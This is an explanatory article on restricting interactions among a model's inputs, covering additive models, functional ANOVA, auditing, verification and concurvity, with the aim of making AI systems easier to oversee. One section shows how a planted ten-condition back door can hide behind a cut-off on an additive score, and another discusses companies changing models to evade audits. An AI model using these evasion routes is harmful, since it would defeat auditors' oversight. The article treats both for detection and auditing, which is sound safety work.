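# Limiting feature interactions to make AI models easier to oversee

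## What does it mean to limit interactions in a model?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Neural networks, which underlie most current AI systems, can combine thousands of inputs at once, so the effect of any one input may depend on many others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes much of the networks' opacity to many features having joint effects that are hard to separate. Some researchers therefore build or train models with fewer interactions, hoping to make them easier for people to check.

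For example, the shingles drug brivudine interacts dangerously with the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil. According to arznei-telegramm's *Warnings about brivudine (Zostex)* (2012), an article in an independent German drug bulletin, brivudine stops the body from breaking down the cancer drug, which can then build up to a fatal level. BfArM's *Dear Doctor Letter (Rote-Hand-Brief) on Zostex® (brivudine)*, a warning from the German drug regulator, rules out the combination even when the cancer drug is in a product for the skin. Scoring each drug's danger separately and adding the two scores would miss the danger of combining them.

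### Splitting a function into terms

One can write any function of several inputs as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a single term that combines all of them:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. In the drug example, brivudine and 5-fluorouracil each have a single-input term, and the pair term represents the lethal effect of combining them. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's interaction order as the largest number of inputs that any one term combines. A model of order 1 has no interactions, and a model of order 2 has interactions between at most two inputs. With 25 inputs, there are 300 possible pair terms, 2,300 possible triple terms and more than 33 million possible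 terms in total.

The formula alone does not determine the terms, because part of an effect can be moved from a single-input term into a pair term without changing any prediction. Two people may therefore interpret the same function in opposite ways. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) removes this ambiguity by counting as a pure interaction only the variance that no smaller set of inputs can explain. Its procedure subtracts the average of each row and column from a pair's table of values, adds those averages to the single-input terms, and repeats until every average is zero. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which exactly one such decomposition exists even when the inputs are correlated. Roughly, every combination of input values must have some real chance of occurring.

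The size of an interaction therefore depends on the data as well as on the model. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) points out that the product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction only if the two inputs are uncorrelated and each averages zero. Otherwise, single-input terms can account for part of it. Correlation can also lead a model to learn interactions that are absent from the process that produced the data. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) warns that even a highly accurate model may contain such spurious interactions, because a combination of two correlated inputs can stand in for a curved effect of one of them. The bound on interaction order still holds when the data change, so a model that is a sum of single-input terms has order 1 on any population.

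### Exclusive-or, worked in full

An additive model scores each input separately and adds the scores. The smallest function it can't capture at all is exclusive-or, which takes two binary inputs and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the four input combinations are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error consists of a constant, which is the average output of 0.5, and a term for each input. The term for x₁ is the average output at each value of x₁, minus the constant. When x₁ is 0, the outputs are 0 and 1, and when x₁ is 1, they are 1 and 0. Both pairs average 0.5, so the term is always zero. By symmetry, the term for x₂ is also zero, so the model predicts 0.5 for every input.

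| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Best additive fit | Pair term | Fit plus pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Adding a single pair term, −2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), makes the fit exact. No choice of single-input scores could do this. In any additive model, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), since each total contains every score once and the constant twice, but for exclusive-or these totals are 0 and 2. Applying a cut-off to the sum does not help either, because both cases with output 1 would have to lie above the cut-off and both cases with output 0 at or below it, and then the totals could not be equal.

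Most interactions are less extreme. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues show that logical AND and logical OR are both exclusive-or with single-input terms added. For AND, again with four equally common cases, the best additive fit gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and it accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The drug example follows the same pattern as AND, so an additive model fitted to such data would overstate the risk for patients who take one drug and understate it for patients who take both.

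On the tabular datasets that Ferrere and colleagues examined, single-input and pair terms often captured most of the variance in a model's output. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to drop the higher terms, but variance is an average over cases. If very few patients in a dataset take both drugs, the pair term explains almost none of the variance, and a developer could delete it with hardly any change in the accuracy score.

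### Order depends on the units

A model's interaction order depends on how its inputs are defined. If we define a new input z as "x₁ and x₂ differ", exclusive-or becomes a model of order 1 in z, because the interaction has moved into the computation of z. The same thing happens on a larger scale with images. "Brake if there is a stop sign" is a rule of order 1 over the concept of a stop sign, but it is enormously complex over pixels, since a pixel has meaning only in combination with others. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of past strokes, has a meaning of its own, from raw data, where a single pixel or word is not useful alone.

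A simple last step can therefore sit on top of an unrestricted network. Most neural classifiers end with a weighted sum over the last layer of hidden units, so they have order 1 in those units before the final conversion to probabilities. That low order doesn't make them easier to check, because nobody knows in advance what the hidden units represent. Seet and colleagues stress that a single neuron often helps encode several unrelated concepts.

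A decision tree can combine many inputs even though each split tests only one, because a path from the root to a leaf combines all the inputs tested along it. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana rely on this when they use trees of depth k to pick up interactions of order k. Seet and colleagues say that even large ensembles of trees lack high-order entanglement because each split tests one input, but that doesn't follow. The order of a model is a property of the whole function from the stated inputs to the output, so it can't be judged from the simplicity of a single step.

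### Three ways to limit interactions

Developers can restrict interactions through the model's form, through a middle layer that people can read, or through the training. A formula from Rudin and colleagues shows the difference between strict limits and tendencies. It minimizes average error plus C times an interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint. Every trained model must satisfy the constraint, but the penalty only discourages violations. Training will still produce a violation wherever it reduces the error by more than it adds to the weighted penalty.

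A designer can set a hard limit on the order of interactions by fixing the model's form before training, so that no dataset can raise it. A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps only the constant and the single-input terms, and a GA2M adds terms for chosen pairs. Each term has a shape function, the curve or surface that gives its score for each value of the input or pair, so a person can inspect a GAM as a set of graphs, one for each input. A neural additive model (NAM) learns each curve with a small neural network, while an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) uses boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees in which each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Refaeli and colleagues study a wider family in which each small network may take a chosen group of inputs.

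A concept bottleneck model first predicts named, human-understandable concepts and then uses them to predict the output. For example, it might predict whether a bird in a photograph has a striped wing, then predict the species from this and other concepts. If the last step is additive and no other path leads to the output, the design puts a hard limit on interactions between concepts. It does not limit interactions within the network that computes the concepts from the pixels.

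One way to limit interactions is to change the training, which discourages them without restricting the model's form. Dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, is the clearest example because Lengerich, Xing and Caruana worked out its effect exactly. If dropout removes each input with probability p, all k inputs in a k-way interaction remain with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, training retains half of the signal from a single input, an eighth from a three-way product and a sixteenth from a four-way product. The same formula holds when dropout removes hidden units instead of inputs, but k then counts hidden units, so the bias is towards interactions among few hidden units, not few inputs.

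Dropout discourages interactions, but a model will still learn one that is strong enough in the data, and a developer who cares about accuracy will want it to. Lengerich and colleagues planted a k-way interaction in a collection of news texts and looked for the dropout rate that gave the best predictions. The best rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3. On records of bicycle hire in New York, where hour, day and week jointly shape demand, the best rate was zero. Weight decay, another standard technique, penalises large weights but did not specifically suppress interactions. Adversarial training, in which developers train on inputs altered within a set limit to cause the most error, also changes the training without restricting the model's form.

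### Built-in structure and post-hoc explanation

Much work on explaining neural networks leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate method to produce an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation. The popular methods LIME and SHAP give each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) presents software that fits an entire low-order additive model to the predictions of an existing black box. The result can look just like a GAM, and Ferrere and colleagues treat the functional ANOVA as the mathematical object common to both approaches. But a GAM makes the decisions itself, whereas after a post-hoc fit the black box still makes them, and they can depend on behavior that the low-order terms failed to capture.

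Scores for single inputs can also hide interactions. Hiabu and colleagues (2023) show in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that one common version of SHAP gives an input its own term plus a share of every interaction that contains it, such as half of each pair and a third of each triple. Effects of opposite sign then cancel. In an example from Hiabu's lecture notes, *Lecture 10*, the score of the first input is x₁ + x₁x₂ − 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the score is 0, as if the input had no influence on the prediction.

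In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, turned doubts of this kind into a general argument for models that are interpretable from the start. The argument begins with fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in the rest.

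Matching a model's outputs is not enough either, because an explanation may use different inputs to produce them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so it can be useful in an approximation even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin also shows heat maps of the image regions that mattered to a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same, and neither shows how the classifier used those regions.

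Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially on structured data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suggests a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

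The point about fidelity is sound but limited. It proves that an explanation differs from the model, but not by how much or whether the difference affects cases that matter. A method that could bound the difference would answer much of the objection. The claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate rests largely on tabular problems and on Rudin's own experience in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes task that required a black box. That experience does not necessarily apply to systems that process raw text or images.

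Rudin's "interpretable" also differs from "low in interactions". The three-rule list has interaction order 3, because the effect of sex depends on both age and prior offences, yet it is short enough to memorise. An additive model with 500 inputs has order 1, but a reader has to study 500 graphs to understand it. Limiting interactions is one of several constraints that may make a model readable, and limiting the number of terms is another.

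### Why safety researchers care

Developers mostly judge an AI system by testing it, but tests only sample its behaviour. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.07 billion possible cases, so a million different tests cover roughly a thousandth of them. An unrestricted model may respond differently to every untested case. If the model is additive, a constant and 60 scores, two for each input, determine its output in every case. Allowing every pair of inputs to interact adds 435 tables of four entries each, which would be tedious but possible to read. Tests are most likely to miss failures that require a rare combination of conditions, which is a form of interaction.

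A person who has read all of a model's terms has, in a sense, covered the untested cases as well, which is the advantage of examining the model's structure over testing a sample of inputs. Verification, as Refaeli and colleagues use the word, is a strict form of this idea. It means checking whether a property holds for every input in a given set, rather than only for those tested. Seet and colleagues give a further reason to examine structure, which applies to more capable systems. Opacity makes it hard to determine what values a model has learned, and a plausible explanation after the fact does not make a model safer if the model reached its output in some other way.

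The arithmetic above depends on each input meaning something to the reader. A language model takes in thousands of word fragments, which lack that kind of meaning. Even when the inputs are meaningful, a readable form does not guarantee that an auditor can prove a given property with reasonable effort, or that reviewers who see the graphs will catch more of the model's mistakes. In the view of Rudin and colleagues, an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and people may well decide not to.

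## What can an auditor prove about a model with few interactions?

An auditor who can read every term of a model may still want a guarantee, for example that no applicant's risk score can ever exceed a limit. A low interaction order makes some guarantees easier to prove because it leaves fewer numbers to check. An unrestricted function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, free values, one for each combination of inputs. An additive model has only 21, a constant and, for each input, the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores. Including every pair term brings the total to 211, and adding every triple brings it to 1,351.

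### Recovering a model from its answers

An auditor can recover an additive model without looking inside it. The auditor switches all 20 inputs off and records the score, then switches each input on alone and records the change. These 21 queries determine the other 1,048,555 outputs, because each output is the starting score plus the recorded changes for the inputs that are on. For a pairwise model, the auditor needs another 190 queries, one for each pair of inputs switched on together. Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck (2022), in *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials*, prove that exact recovery takes at least as many queries as there are possible terms, no matter which queries the auditor chooses. With fewer queries, at least two different functions of the permitted order would fit all the answers.

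Approximate recovery can take far fewer queries when there are many inputs. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) proves that an auditor can do it with random input combinations, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The method estimates the size of every possible term from the sample and discards the terms with small estimates. It works because a low-order function whose output stays between −1 and 1 can have only a limited number of large terms, however many inputs it has. Going from 20 inputs to 400 raises the number of possible terms in a pairwise model from 211 to 80,201, but at most doubles the paper's bound on the number of queries.

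The bound rises steeply with the interaction order. Halving the permitted squared error multiplies the bound by 4 for an additive model, by 8 for a pairwise model and by 64 for a model of order 5. Some of this rise is unavoidable. Eskenazis and colleagues show that with many inputs, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵈ, where d is the order.

The guarantee also concerns the average error when all input combinations are equally common, and an auditor may care more about the largest error. A low order limits that error too. By a standard inequality, the error at any single combination is at most the square root of the product of the number of terms and the average squared error. With 20 inputs and an average squared error of 0.001, this limit is about 0.15 for an additive model and 0.46 for a pairwise one. An unrestricted function with the same average squared error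 could give −1 instead of 1 at 262 combinations.

All of this assumes that the auditor sees scores, not only yes-or-no decisions, and already knows the interaction order. The 21 queries cannot establish that a model is additive, because a developer could add an exception at any combination the auditor did not query without changing any recorded answer. The auditor therefore has to confirm the order from the model's code and weights.

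*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies audits where the company can change its model afterwards, as long as it keeps giving the same answers to the queries already made. The auditor knows what kind of model the company uses and wants to estimate a property such as demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. If that kind of model can fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling, because an answer about one case reveals nothing about the others. In experiments with common models for tabular data, models that could fit more patterns were also easier to manipulate in this way. Godinot and colleagues hope to persuade regulators to demand more than the ability to send queries. Greater access would help with an additive model that returns its scores, because once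 the auditor has confirmed the model's form, 21 answers leave the company no way to change it.

### Testing small combinations

Software testers have long used a similar idea. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.

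If no failure needs more than four conditions, a tester only has to cover every combination of four settings. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ complete combinations, but only 48,450,000 ways to set four of the inputs. Each test covers 4,845 of these, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover them all. One tool covered all pairs of settings with 180 tests.

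Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must combine to trigger the worst fault in a program. They add that the method suits inputs with few possible values and may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends covering combinations of four to six settings but likewise offers no guarantee of finding every defect. The rule about small combinations comes from observing programs that people wrote. A trained neural network need not follow it, but a model with a fixed interaction order does so by construction.

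However, a failure can require more conditions than the model's interaction order. Many small effects can add up to a failure in a low-order model, even though no term combines more than one or two inputs. Tests of small combinations can miss such a failure, but an auditor who has the terms can find it by adding them.

### Which questions have quick answers

Even for an additive model, some questions require a search through combinations of inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses how the computation needed grows with the size of the model for several kinds of explanation. One kind is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee a decision, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a lender's model approves applications that reach a cut-off score, and one applicant clears it by 10 points. Changing an input to its worst value would lower the score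 by 2 points for age, 3 for address, 4 for job and 12 for income. If age, address and job all took their worst values, the score would fall by only 9 points, so the applicant's income alone guarantees approval.

The auditor can use the same figures to find the smallest change that could reverse the decision, which is a change in income. Both answers come from finding the worst case for each input separately and adding them up. This shortcut fails in an unrestricted network, because the effect of changing someone's job may depend on their income. Even in an additive model, the auditor must know the lowest point of each shape function. If an input has only a few possible values, the auditor can try them all. If the input is continuous and the curve is a spline, a chain of simple polynomials, the auditor can calculate the lowest point. A neural network can produce a curve so intricate that finding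 its lowest point is a hard problem.

It can also be hard to tell whether an input ever affects a decision. Suppose three inputs can each add 20 points, a fourth can add 5, and the cut-off is 50. Without the fourth input, the possible totals are 0, 20, 40 and 60, and adding 5 points moves none of them across the cut-off. The fourth input therefore never changes a decision, even though its graph shows that it changes the score. With many inputs and irregular scores, an auditor may have to search an enormous number of totals to find out whether an input can change a decision.

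The table below simplifies the main results. "Easy" means the time needed grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions about computation, no method is fast in every case.

| Task | Additive, few values per input | Additive, continuous inputs, spline curves | Additive, continuous inputs, neural or boosted-tree curves | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
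| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Smallest change that reverses a decision | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Whether an input ever affects a decision | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values of a numerical prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values of a yes-or-no decision | Hard, but easy with coarse scores | Hard | Hard | Hard |

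The last two rows concern the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the inputs. When an additive model predicts a number, such as a price, this equals the input's own score minus the average of that score. When the model makes a yes-or-no decision, the cut-off means this formula no longer holds, and the calculation involves counting the combinations of the other inputs that reach the cut-off.

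Bassan and colleagues suggest two ways to make hard tasks easy. A developer can divide continuous inputs into a limited number of ranges, as many additive-model programs already do, which puts the model in the first column of results. A developer can also round the scores. If 20 inputs each contribute a whole number from 0 to 10, only 201 totals are possible, and a program can add one input at a time and count the combinations that reach each total. Either step may make the model less accurate.

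These results cover only models of order 1, and Bassan and colleagues leave interactions to future work. Proofs are likely to be harder at order 2. For example, a model might have three yes-or-no inputs and add one point for each pair that differs. At most two of the three pairs can differ at once, so the true maximum is 2, but an auditor who adds the best value of each term gets 3. Finding the true maximum for a large set of such terms is the maximum cut problem, which is known to be hard. A computer can try every combination of 20 inputs, but not of 200. An auditor may therefore be able to read a pairwise model without being able to prove how it behaves in the worst case.

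### Checking the curves of a neural additive model

"Hard" describes the worst case, and the small networks inside a neural additive model are often manageable. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays above a given value throughout a range of inputs. The method first runs the verifier on each small network separately, using repeated halving to narrow down the lowest value the network can reach near the person's actual input. It then ranks the inputs by how much they could damage the decision, and uses halving again to find how many of them can vary without changing it. For a general network, the number of checks needed to find the smallest set of inputs that must stay fixed to guarantee the decision can double with every extra input. Here, the number of checks on the full model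 grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

The older method used for comparison drops inputs one at a time until it can remove no more. On a breast cancer dataset, the new method needed 4 inputs on average to guarantee a decision and took 36 seconds, while the older method needed about 16 and took more than 10 minutes. On a dataset of home-equity loans, the new method again needed fewer inputs, 5.6 against 9.5 for the better version of the older method, but it took longer, at 318 seconds against 250.

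Another experiment tested whether sampling a model's curves is enough to prove something about its decisions. People usually interpret a neural additive model by plotting its curves from sampled points. The experiment replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds. However, only 31% of the resulting explanations guaranteed the decision on a credit dataset, and only 25% did on the home-equity data. A curve can dip sharply between two sampled points in a way that a plot will not show.

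Each proof covers only one decision and changes of limited size to one person's data, and it does not show that the decision was correct. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art networks. An additive form helps because it replaces one large verification problem with many small ones.

### A hidden rule with ten conditions

A limit on interactions may also rule out some dangerous behaviour. Suppose someone wants to plant a hidden rule that outputs 1 when ten yes-or-no inputs are all on and 0 otherwise. If all combinations are equally common, the rule fires in 1 case out of 1,024. To find the best low-order approximation, we can code each input as +1 for on and −1 for off, then use Eskenazis and Ivanisvili's formula for the coefficient of each term. The formula averages, over all combinations, the output times the product of the inputs in the term.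 Only the case with all ten inputs on contributes, so each of the 1,024 possible terms has a coefficient of 1/1024.

The additive model with the smallest squared error keeps the constant and the ten single-input terms. When all ten inputs are on, it outputs 11/1024, or about 0.01, instead of 1. The table shows how slowly the approximation improves as the permitted order rises. It also includes parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the ten inputs are on. Parity consists of a constant and one ten-way term, so the best fit of any lower order outputs 0.5 for every input.

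| Highest order allowed | Hidden rule: output when all ten inputs are on | Parity: output for any combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/1024 (0.01) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 56/1024 (0.05) | 0.5 |
| 5 | 638/1024 (0.62) | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1023/1024 (0.999) | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | Exact |

More generally, an additive score can't hide a rare exception because any two different additive models of yes-or-no inputs give different scores on at least half of all input combinations, although the differences may be small. Subtracting one model from the other gives a difference that is also additive. Unless that difference is constant, there is some input that always changes it, so the models give different scores on at least one of any two combinations that differ only in that input. For pairwise models the minimum is a quarter of all combinations, and for order d it is 1 in 2ᵈ. A rule that fires once in 1,024 combinations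 therefore needs order 10.

This protection disappears if a cut-off follows the sum. If each of the ten inputs adds one point when it is on, and the model outputs 1 only when the total exceeds 9.5, the model computes exactly the hidden rule even though its score is additive. A smooth output function offers little more protection. Many additive classifiers add up scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and convert the total into a probability. If the total starts at −190 and each input that is on adds 20, the probability is 0.99995 when all ten are on and 0.00005 when nine are.

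An auditor can still find the rule easily by reading the scores. Setting every input to its highest-scoring value gives a total of 10, which is above the cut-off, so the model can output 1. Tests are much less likely to find the rule. A random test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering it, and a set of tests that covers every combination of four inputs might not include the case where all ten are on.

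A sum of single-input scores cannot compute parity, even with a cut-off. When eight of the ten inputs are off, parity is the exclusive-or of the other two, which no cut-off on such a sum can reproduce.

A limit on interactions excludes functions based on their structure, regardless of their purpose. The rule with ten conditions could be a back door, a secret trigger that someone planted to make a model misbehave, or a safety interlock that lets a machine start only when ten checks have all passed. An additive model can represent either rule only if it applies a cut-off to the summed score. Parity also has legitimate uses, such as detecting corrupted data. A developer who adopts a limit therefore needs to ask which legitimate rules the task requires, and an auditor needs to check what happens to the score after the sum.

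### Log-odds and probabilities

Even whether an interaction exists can depend on the output function. The product x₁x₂ of two positive numbers contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. Lengerich and colleagues mixed the two forms in different proportions and found that the interaction shrank steadily as the logarithm's share grew. A claim that a model has order 1 is therefore incomplete without the scale on which its terms are added.

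For people affected by a decision, the scale that matters is usually probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model puts Alice's risk at 10% and Bob's at 25%, and classes anyone at 50% or above as high-risk. Increasing a certain input by one unit adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's odds go from 1 to 9 up to 5 to 9, which raises her risk to about 36%. Bob's go from 1 to 3 up to 5 to 3, which raises his to 62.5%. The same change in the input adds about 26 percentage points for Alice and 37.5 for Bob, and only Bob becomes high-risk. Each input's effect on the probability depends on all the other inputs, so the model has interactions on that scale even though it has none in log-odds.

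As a remedy, Dervovic and colleagues replace the S-shaped conversion to probability with the straight line that fits it best, cut off at 0 and 1. The developer only has to divide each coefficient by about 5.2, without retraining the model. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so a one-unit increase adds 31 percentage points for everyone, up to the ceiling of 100%. On a range of credit and bankruptcy datasets, the change made little difference to how well the models ranked people by risk, but it hurt the accuracy of the probabilities somewhat more. In a study, 36 participants reasoned more accurately about the straight-line version.

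The straight-line version is easier to read, but it does not restore the protection against hidden rules. If a model gives each of ten inputs one point, subtracts 9 from the total and limits the result to between 0 and 1, it again outputs 1 only when all ten inputs are on.

### Different curves with the same predictions

When inputs are correlated, additive models with very different curves can make the same predictions. Suppose two temperature sensors always agree in the training data. One model adds the first sensor's reading to a score. Another adds 100 times that reading and subtracts 99 times the second sensor's reading. Both models have the same outputs on the training data, so that data gives no reason to prefer either one. But if one sensor later drifts by a degree, the second model's score may jump by about 100 points.

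Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when some combination of curves for different inputs cancels out, at least approximately, across the data. This can happen even when the inputs have no linear correlation. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives such an example, in which one input is a random number centred on zero and the other is its absolute value. A neural additive model can learn a curve for the first input that matches the second, and then split the effect between them in any proportion.

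The ambiguity has affected public policy. In 2002 researchers found that a popular program for fitting additive models could overstate the effect of air pollution on health and understate the uncertainty of that estimate. One of these errors occurred when the curves were strongly correlated. According to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), the discovery delayed a document that the US Environmental Protection Agency was preparing for its review of air-quality standards.

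Siems and colleagues propose adding a training penalty that grows with the average correlation between pairs of curves. They trained 60 neural additive models on California house prices from different random starting points, with and without the penalty. Without it, the curves for the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other out, and the apparent importance of correlated inputs varied widely between models. With the penalty, the cancellation disappeared and the importances became more consistent, but the average test error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

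The penalty does not identify the right explanation. If two inputs are identical, it pushes the model to rely on an arbitrary one of them. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, add that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other non-linearly, and give an example in which the curves are still hard to interpret despite a strong penalty. They suggest a penalty that also detects non-linear dependence, and favour showing experts several models that predict about equally well instead of a single one. They also note that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Developers can remove this simpler ambiguity by requiring every curve to average zero.

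Even with concurvity, the curves of a finished model describe exactly how that model computes its score, so an auditor who sees two steep curves with opposite effects has found a real weakness. But concurvity makes the curves unreliable as evidence about house prices or air pollution, and the next version of the model may have very different ones.

### Separating pair effects from single effects

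Pair terms that have absorbed single-input effects can seriously mislead an auditor. Lengerich and colleagues found examples in boosted-tree models before applying their procedure for separating the two. In a model of California house prices, the pair term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Separation removed that oddity and made the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco clear. In a model trained to imitate the COMPAS risk scores, separation reversed the sign of many single-input effects. Before it, an auditor could have concluded that a factor lowered the score when it actually raised it.

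One common training method for GA2Ms fits the single-input curves first and the pair terms afterwards, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lengerich and colleagues trained such a model to predict deaths in intensive care. The separation barely changed the curve for age, but it considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that was involved in many interactions.

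The separation is quick to compute, but the auditor first has to estimate how common each combination of inputs is. Lengerich and colleagues tried treating all combinations as equally common, using their frequencies in the training data, and blending these two approaches. In the COMPAS example, the choice changed the size of the effects and occasionally their sign. An audit report on a pairwise model should therefore state which population the curves refer to.

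### Stand-ins for forbidden inputs

Correlated inputs also make it harder for an auditor to prove that a decision does not depend on a forbidden characteristic, such as ethnicity. The auditor can easily confirm that no term in an additive model uses the characteristic directly, but other inputs may still stand in for it, as a postcode can where ethnic groups live in different districts.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that such a substitution may barely increase a model's error. They generated artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs, and trained a neural additive model on those three. Its error was 0.528. When they replaced one of the inputs with another that was closely related to it but not a direct cause of the outcome, the error was 0.539, a difference no larger than the typical variation between training runs. If the replaced input had been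 a forbidden one, removing it would have changed little besides the list of inputs. A penalty on concurvity could make this problem worse, since it may concentrate the whole effect on the substitute.

Because an additive model's score is a sum of contributions from its inputs, an auditor can split the difference between two groups' average scores exactly by input. A gap of 10 points might consist of 6 points from postcode, 3 from income and 1 from age. The auditor can then ask whether each contribution is justified, and the developer can flatten or remove the curve for any input whose contribution is not. The auditor needs data on which group people belong to, and the split is exact only for scores, not for decisions made by applying a cut-off. If the developer removes postcode and retrains the model, the auditor has to repeat the calculation, because other inputs correlated with postcode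 may take over its role.

Pair terms let a model use two features together as a stand-in. Latitude or longitude alone reveals little about who lives in a place, but together they can identify a single neighbourhood. A pairwise score can treat that neighbourhood as an isolated exception, which an additive score cannot do. Adding a cut-off to an additive score again weakens this protection, because high scores for one band of latitude and one band of longitude may exceed the cut-off only where the two bands cross.

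## How much accuracy do additive models lose on tabular data?

A model that cannot represent an interaction loses accuracy wherever the task depends on that interaction. Researchers have measured this loss mostly on tabular data, and the results vary widely. On census records, an additive model predicts people's income bracket as well as an unrestricted model does. On bicycle hire records, its error is more than twice as large, although adding terms for pairs of features removes most of the difference. The gap also depends on which unrestricted model is used for comparison, and the best of these improved greatly during 2025 and 2026.

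### How developers train the main models

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) starts with a constant prediction, such as the average number of bicycles hired per hour. The training program subtracts the predictions from the true values and fits a small decision tree to the errors, using only the first input. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the first input's curve, recalculates the errors and does the same for the second input. After the last input it returns to the first, and it may repeat the cycle thousands of times. Making small updates to each input in turn keeps the first input from absorbing an effect that it shares with a correlated one. Every tree in the curve for the hour of day depends only on the hour, so the trees add up to a single graph with many small steps.

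To add pair terms, the program next estimates how much each possible pair of inputs would reduce the errors left by the single-input curves. It keeps the highest-ranked pairs and, for each one, grows small trees that can use both inputs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual ranking method considers only pairs, so it cannot find an interaction that needs three inputs.

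To train a neural additive model (NAM), a program runs all its small networks on each batch of examples, adds their outputs to a constant and compares the total with the true value. It then adjusts the weights of all the networks at once to reduce the error. The networks aren't connected to each other, so the inputs are combined only in the final sum.

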